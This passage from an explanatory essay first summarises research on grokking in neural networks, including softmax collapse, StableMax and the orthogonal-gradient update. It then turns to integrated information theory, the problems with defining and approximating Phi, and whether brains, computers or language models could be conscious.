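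Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Once it happens, the gradient for the correct answer, which determines how training changes that answer's logit, is also exactly zero. The wrong answers can still produce small updates, but these aren't enough. When Prieto and colleagues removed the correct answers' gradients from a network that was generalising, its progress stopped.

Most of their experiments used arithmetic modulo 113, which has 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 40 per cent of the pairs. They did not use weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The network memorised the training pairs and never did better than chance on the others. With more training data, it began to generalise, then stalled when softmax collapse began. The collapse began later if the softmax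 used 64-bit arithmetic.

The logits get so large because, once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss without changing any prediction, just by multiplying all its logits by the same number. Doubling the correct class's lead from 5 to 10, for example, cuts the loss from about 0.007 to 0.00005. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. Many networks can do it by making their weights larger. If a network has three layers of weights and no bias terms, increasing every weight by 10 per cent multiplies the logits by 1.1³, or about 1.33. After the networks had fitted their training data, their updates aligned closely with the direction that enlarges the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer (1 would be perfect alignment). Training at that stage therefore mostly makes the networks more confident, which delays generalisation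 and can eventually cause the collapse that prevents it.

They tested the two halves of this account separately. To prevent collapse, they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that changes more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

StableMax calculates the probability of an answer by dividing its s(x) by the sum of s(x) over all answers. With logits of 8.5 and −8.5, a lead of 17, it gives the correct answer a probability of 9.5/(9.5 + 0.105), or about 98.9 per cent, so the network still has a loss to learn from. With StableMax the same network grokked without weight decay. The total size of its weights grew as it grokked, which counts against the idea that grokking requires the weights to shrink.

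To prevent naïve loss minimisation itself, they removed the part of the gradient that points along the current weights θ. With g for the gradient and η for the step size, the update rule, called ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad"), is

θ_new = θ − η [ g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ ].

If θ = (3, 4) and g = (−2, −1), then θ·g = −10 and θ·θ = 25. The bracket becomes (−2, −1) + 0.4 × (3, 4) = (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to θ. Prieto and colleagues proved that a small enough step of this kind still lowers the loss, unless the bracket is zero. In a small transformer learning subtraction modulo 113, ⊥Grad reached 100 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs within 400 steps, with no initial period of memorisation. In another test it generalised sooner than the best weight-decay setting they had found.

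This also suggests why weight decay works and why its effect comes late. It pulls the weights in the opposite direction to naïve loss minimisation. At first naïve loss minimisation is stronger, but as the loss shrinks, growing the weights reduces it less and less. Eventually the two balance, leaving only useful changes.

The evidence that these mechanisms can delay or block grokking is strong, because removing each one has the predicted effect. But they don't fully explain grokking. Some shallow networks grok without weight decay when trained on squared error, which penalises logits that overshoot. Prieto and colleagues found that deeper networks in the same setting didn't grok, even though squared error involves no softmax that could collapse. They also say their analysis mainly covers networks in which scaling the weights scales the logits, and doesn't yet explain why grokking is so sudden.

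The two fixes are not general improvements either. StableMax lowered an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.3 to 65.9 per cent. With GPT-2 small, an early language model, the right token was among the top five guesses 51.9 per cent of the time, down from 60.5 per cent without StableMax. ⊥Grad lowered both scores by less than one percentage point and raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, by nearly three points.

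Rounding can matter even without softmax collapse, because computers don't always get the same total when they add the same numbers in a different order. Suppose 112 wrong answers all trail the correct one by 17. If you add their exponentials to 1 one at a time in 32-bit arithmetic, each is lost to rounding. If you add them together first, they come to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is large enough to change the total. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, tested how much such differences matter by training a transformer with only 11,856 parameters on addition modulo 10. Each pair of runs had the same random seed, and so the same starting weights and data order. Switching from one processor thread to four, which changes only the order of addition, changed whether the network grokked for 49 of 300 seeds. With seed 57, for instance, accuracy on unseen sums fell from 80 per cent to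 zero. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds.

The overall success rate hardly changed in either comparison (74 against 81 of 300, and 86 against 85 of 100). Softmax collapse, by contrast, pushes outcomes towards failure. Ootani first thought that both the thread count and the GPU affected how often networks grok, but both effects disappeared with more seeds. These networks also generalised soon after they began to memorise, so they may not be typical of grokking with a long delay. Prieto and colleagues saw complete failure turn into success on several tasks, which chance flips of this kind are unlikely to explain. The flips are still a good reason not to trust a small difference between a few training runs.

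## What the measures can say about consciousness in brains and machines

A synergy score describes how a system holds its information. To treat a high score as a sign of consciousness, you need a theory that links the two, and IIT is the most ambitious one available. Mediano and his co-authors have spent years checking whether Φ, its central quantity, can support such a link, and they have a higher opinion of the idea behind Φ than of its mathematics.

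### Six measures that disagree

Researchers have proposed several practical versions of Φ for real data. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) tested five of them, along with causal density for comparison, on the same simulated networks. Each node's next value was a weighted sum of the nodes' present values plus random noise. To keep the comparison fair, they split every network into equal halves and looked for the split that minimised each measure.

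| Measure | What it captures | Behaviour in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Predictive information lost by splitting the system | Erratic, and negative when nodes are strongly correlated |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting the system | Mostly follows shared noise |
| Integrated synergy | Synergy between the parts about the future | Reflects both integration and independence |
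| Decoder-based Φ | Accuracy lost in decoding the past if you ignore links between the parts | Reflects both |
| Geometric Φ | Distance to the nearest system with the links cut | Mostly follows connection strength |
| Causal density | Average flow of information from one part to another | Reflects both |

The smallest test had two nodes. Each node's next value was 0.4 times its own present value plus 0.4 times the other's, plus noise, and the researchers made the noise in the two nodes increasingly similar. The pair's present state carries 0.74 bits of information about its next state, however similar the noise is. Whole-minus-sum Φ starts at 0.12 bits and falls towards −0.74 as the nodes become copies of each other. Stochastic interaction grows without limit, geometric Φ stays constant, and the other three measures fall to zero.

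The researchers compared six wiring patterns for eight-node networks. The fully connected network scored lowest on all six measures, which is reassuring. But a plain one-way ring, in which each node influences only the next, scored highest on four of them. That ring scores lowest on a standard index of "small-world" structure, which is high for networks that combine tight clusters with short routes. When the researchers weakened all the connections, whole-minus-sum Φ was no longer highest for the ring but for two networks that an earlier study had designed to maximise it.

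Mediano and colleagues recommended developing integrated synergy, decoder-based Φ and causal density further. On random networks, all three measures peaked when the nodes were moderately correlated, as a measure of complexity should. But they are still only candidates, because the tests used only linear systems with Gaussian noise and the synergy measure relied on the minimum-mutual-information rule.

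*Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) later tested the corrected measure Φᴿ on very different systems. In a simulation of 256 oscillators in eight communities, Φᴿ was zero when the oscillators were out of step and peaked in a narrow band between disorder and full synchrony. It was also higher in cellular automata with complex patterns than in those that settle into fixed or repeating ones. However, flipping 5 per cent of the recorded oscillator states could reduce Φᴿ by 70 per cent. The paper deliberately sets consciousness aside. Few people would call a row of black and white cells conscious, so the more kinds of complex system have a high Φᴿ, the weaker a high value is as evidence of experience.

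### Why Φ has no value for a brain

These measures are all proxies for IIT's Φ. In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue that most real systems have no well-defined value of Φ.

To calculate Φ, you first choose a graining by deciding what counts as a unit, how long a time step lasts and what states each unit can be in. You then need the probability of each next state given only the present state. You repeat this for every possible graining and keep the one that gives the largest Φ. Under many grainings, however, the next state depends on past states as well as the present one, which is a problem for the calculation.

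Suppose a dial with four positions moves on one place at every step, and a coarse-graining records only whether it is in the first half or the second. If the dial is in the first half now, it will still be there at the next step if it has just arrived, but not if it was already there a step ago. The present recorded state alone therefore doesn't give the probability that the dial will stay in that half.

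For the dial, you can assume that all four positions are equally likely, which gives an answer of one half. That assumption fails in an example from Barrett and Mediano, where a number goes up or down by 1 at random, for ever, and the graining records only whether it is above some threshold. A number one step above the threshold has a 50 per cent chance of staying above it on the next move, while a higher number is certain to stay above. To work out the overall chance of staying above, you need to know how likely each value is. IIT's rule is to treat all states as equally likely, but the number has no upper limit, and you can't spread probability evenly over infinitely many values.

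Brain activity has memory at many scales, from currents through single ion channels to scalp recordings. Since Φ is the maximum over all grainings, Barrett and Mediano conclude that it is undefined if even one graining has memory. A defender of IIT could avoid this conclusion by excluding the grainings with memory, but would then need to justify the exclusion from the theory's axioms.

They raise two further problems. A neuron's voltage has no precise limits, so "all states equally likely" makes no sense for it either. Version 3.0 of IIT, the current one in 2019, also needs a distance between states but doesn't specify how to measure it. For example, the states (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 7 apart if you add the differences, 5 apart in a straight line, and 4 apart if only the larger difference counts.

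In *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020), Kleiner and Tull suggested fixing the memory problem by working with whole future trajectories as well as the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply in their 2026 review that this doesn't address the source of the problem. At one stage, the algorithm has to calculate how one part will evolve while assuming nothing about the present state of another, so it assigns probabilities to the other part's possible states. If the past matters too, those probabilities still don't determine how the first part will evolve. Assuming that every possible history is equally likely doesn't always work either. For the random walk, the answer never converges, however much history you include.

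The only solution may be a formula that depends on the shape of a system's state at a single instant, perhaps the state of its electromagnetic field. That would be a large change, because it would make IIT less a theory of causes. In the review, Mediano and his co-authors say they are agnostic about whether any revision can make the algorithm both well-defined and compatible with physics. Anyone who found such a revision would still have to prove that no other formula fits the axioms.

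### Proxies and weak IIT

Every measure of Φ that researchers have applied to brain data is a proxy, because Φ has no definite value for a brain. Researchers often call these measures approximations, and Barrett and colleagues object to the word. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, because both give a definite answer and you can calculate the largest possible gap between them. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for living standards, because no formula connects the two.

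The most successful proxy is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers give the brain a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the electrical response on the scalp. They turn the response into ones and zeros, count the distinct patterns, and compare that with the count for random data with the same overall activity. In deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in some brain-injured patients, the response stays local or looks much the same at every electrode, and PCI is low. In conscious people, the response spreads further and varies more. Doctors have used PCI to assess patients who can't respond.

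Mediano's group accepts these results but disputes how far they support IIT. In *The strength of weak integrated information theory* (2022), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues point out that a sufficiently varied response could in principle give a high PCI even if it never spread. PCI also uses a pulse at one place, whereas calculating Φ requires considering every possible state of every part. PCI is therefore evidence that conscious brains combine variety with integration, which other theories also allow, but it doesn't test the rest of IIT.

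They therefore split the theory in two. Strong IIT is the claim that consciousness is identical to the theory's quantities in any physical system. In weak IIT, researchers look for measures of brain activity that track features of consciousness and help explain them. Weak IIT keeps the original ideas of integration and differentiation but makes no claims beyond the brain. It predicts that activity in a conscious brain should be both interdependent and diverse.

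Even weak IIT has mixed evidence so far. Some practical versions of Φ fall when people lose consciousness, but in one study of anaesthesia, decoder-based Φ fell in one frequency band of the brain's electrical activity and rose in all the others. Mediano and colleagues find the mixed results unsurprising because the measures behave so differently in simple simulations. That is fair, but with such varied measures, a researcher who can choose among six of them and several frequency bands has many chances to find the expected result.

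Psychedelic drugs increase one ingredient of consciousness, the diversity of brain signals, while weakening the other, the statistical links between brain regions. The resulting state has no obvious place on a scale that runs only from unconscious to fully conscious, so a single number may not be enough to measure consciousness.

In *What it is like to be a bit*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2021) propose using ΦID instead of a single scale. They assume for the sake of argument that Φᴿ measures the level of consciousness. Because Φᴿ is a sum of different terms, two systems can have the same Φᴿ and share none of its terms, like the coins whose parity persists and the pair in which one part's bit moves to the other. Only the first of these is causally emergent, so on this view only some kinds of consciousness would be emergent. They suggest that different terms may correspond to different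 "modes of consciousness", such as the loss of self that people report in deep meditation.

Taken literally, the assumption implies that two parts passing a single bit between them are conscious. Mediano answered a question along these lines at a session hosted by Qualiaheads, who published his answers in paraphrase. By their account, he said that nobody can say what a system that only transfers information would feel like, and that most interesting systems aren't of that kind. He added that if experiments showed that transfer makes no difference to consciousness, it could make sense to revise strong IIT so that such systems have no Φ. He preferred to link particular terms to particular mental phenomena, some of which we group together and call consciousness, rather than sort the terms by whether they contribute to it.

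The best evidence for this programme comes from brain scans. Luppi, Mediano and others used synergy to define a "synergistic workspace", a version of the global workspace described by a rival theory of consciousness. Luppi and colleagues report that Φᴿ decreased between the same sets of brain regions in patients with chronic disorders of consciousness and in volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol. It recovered when the volunteers woke up. Whole-minus-sum Φ didn't show this shared pattern. The recovery is the most persuasive result because it comes from comparing the same people with and without consciousness. But an anaesthetic changes many things in the brain at once, so a measure can track consciousness closely without measuring what consciousness depends on.

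In the Qualiaheads paraphrase, Mediano says that psychedelics reduce causal decoupling in the default mode network, a set of brain regions active when the mind wanders, and that this reduction correlates with reports of losing the sense of self. Those findings were unpublished at the time.

### A defence of strong IIT

The 2026 review is more favorable to strong IIT than this might suggest. It credits the theory with an account of why visual space feels extended, based on grids of neurons, and of why time seems to flow, based on one-way chains. No other major theory has attempted this. The review also defends the theory against two common objections.

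In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a grid of simple logic gates, all switched off, has a Φ that grows without limit as you add gates. If Φ is the amount of consciousness, a large enough idle grid would be more conscious than a person. Barrett and colleagues answer that one number can't describe a state of consciousness, and they would also ask how complex its contents are and how much they change over time. By IIT's own account of space, the idle grid would experience an empty, unchanging expanse, which is about as little experience as there could be.

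This makes the conclusion less absurd but amends the theory, since IIT's official position is that Φ is the quantity of consciousness. The review also concedes that a grid with any consciousness at all may still look like a problem. Weak IIT avoids this difficulty because it requires a brain to actually visit many states, and the idle grid visits only one.

The other objection is that IIT implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness is nearly everywhere. The review accepts that it does. In IIT, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at any moment, though most of these systems are tiny and have almost no content. Proponents call them "ontological dust". Barrett and colleagues think this is no stranger than the standard view, in which consciousness arises from wholly unconscious matter by some unknown means. They suggest calling the dust "proto-consciousness" if the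 label bothers people.

The group has softened one of its criticisms of IIT. In 2022, Mediano and colleagues called the theory's postulates logically inconsistent, because consciousness is supposed to be intrinsic to a system, yet whether a system is conscious depends on how it compares with overlapping systems. In 2026, largely the same authors offered a reading that avoids the contradiction, in which "intrinsic" means independent of any observer's point of view rather than independent of surrounding matter.

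### Computers

IIT's supporters apply the theory to a computer's hardware. They hold that a set of physical parts forms a conscious whole only if it is more integrated than every set that overlaps it. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a conventional computer would probably fail this test and break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) concludes that human-level AI on such a machine would not be conscious, and neither would a flawless simulation of a human brain. Under IIT, a silicon brain would be conscious if it had the same physical causal structure as ours.

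Supporters have checked this on an idealised model. In *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT's measures to a basic stored-program computer built from two-state units. They concluded that it could simulate another system exactly without having the same experience. But nobody has calculated Φ for a real computer. IIT requires you to consider every graining of a chip. These include its gates, which have two states and update on a clock, but also the continuously varying voltages inside each transistor and coarse descriptions with memory, like the one of the dial. If Barrett and Mediano are right, a chip's Φ is undefined for the same reasons as a brain's. They don't draw this conclusion themselves, but it follows from their argument, and it counts equally against anyone who would use Φ to show that a computer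 is conscious.

Beyond idealised models, only the argument from wiring remains, and it has some force. Barrett and colleagues accept that in simple models you can work out much of the cause–effect structure without calculating Φ, by checking which groups of units you can't divide without cutting a connection. But a real processor has a great many connections. To show that it breaks down into small parts, you have to show that the parts are more integrated than the larger sets that contain them, which requires calculating Φ. Even if the argument succeeds, the small parts would each still have some consciousness, on the review's account of panpsychism.

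Researchers could apply one of the proxies to software instead of Φ. The calculation is easy enough, since Φᴿ needs only a record of how some variables change over time. But researchers trust PCI because they tested it on people whose state they already knew, such as volunteers awake and in deep sleep, and no one has a set of programs already known to be conscious or unconscious. Researchers would also have to decide what corresponds to the magnetic pulse and whether to record transistors, artificial neurons or words, and the result could depend on the choice. Some programs would score high for the wrong reason. A simple program could answer a given input with the same random-looking string of bits every time, and a count of distinct patterns would put it near the maximum.

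Weak IIT does not justify this step, because its claims are only about the brain. Luppi and colleagues are slightly more open to it. They chose information theory partly because it describes dynamics without tying them to any physical material, but they add that some materials may suit the dynamics of consciousness better than others.

The synergistic core in language models doesn't show that they are conscious. Mediano and his co-authors called it brain-like, but they don't claim that the models are conscious. Unlike the anaesthesia results, which compare one brain in two states, the language-model results compare parts of a model with each other, and any network will have a most synergistic part. If synergy alone were enough for consciousness, there would be a case for calling the cellular automata conscious too.

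Mediano's frequent co-author Anil Seth concludes, with Block and Tononi, that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is (*Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, *Nature*, 2026). They separate intelligence from consciousness, question whether computation is enough for consciousness, and appeal to theories in which the physical material matters. In his earlier paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth ties consciousness to being a living organism, and allows that conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

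Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, disputes the first of the three reasons. The *Nature* article defines intelligence so broadly, as performing functions of any kind, that anything a cognitive scientist could measure in an AI counts as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness. Fleming objects that this definition settles the question by argument before anyone has run an experiment. The objection doesn't address the other two reasons.

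Mediano did not sign that article, and he takes no position in his own papers on whether any AI is or could be conscious. At the Qualiaheads session, someone asked him about the ethics of a consciousness detector, which would have to trade missed cases against false alarms. He answered, again in the hosts' paraphrase, that understanding consciousness better should lead to new ethical developments.
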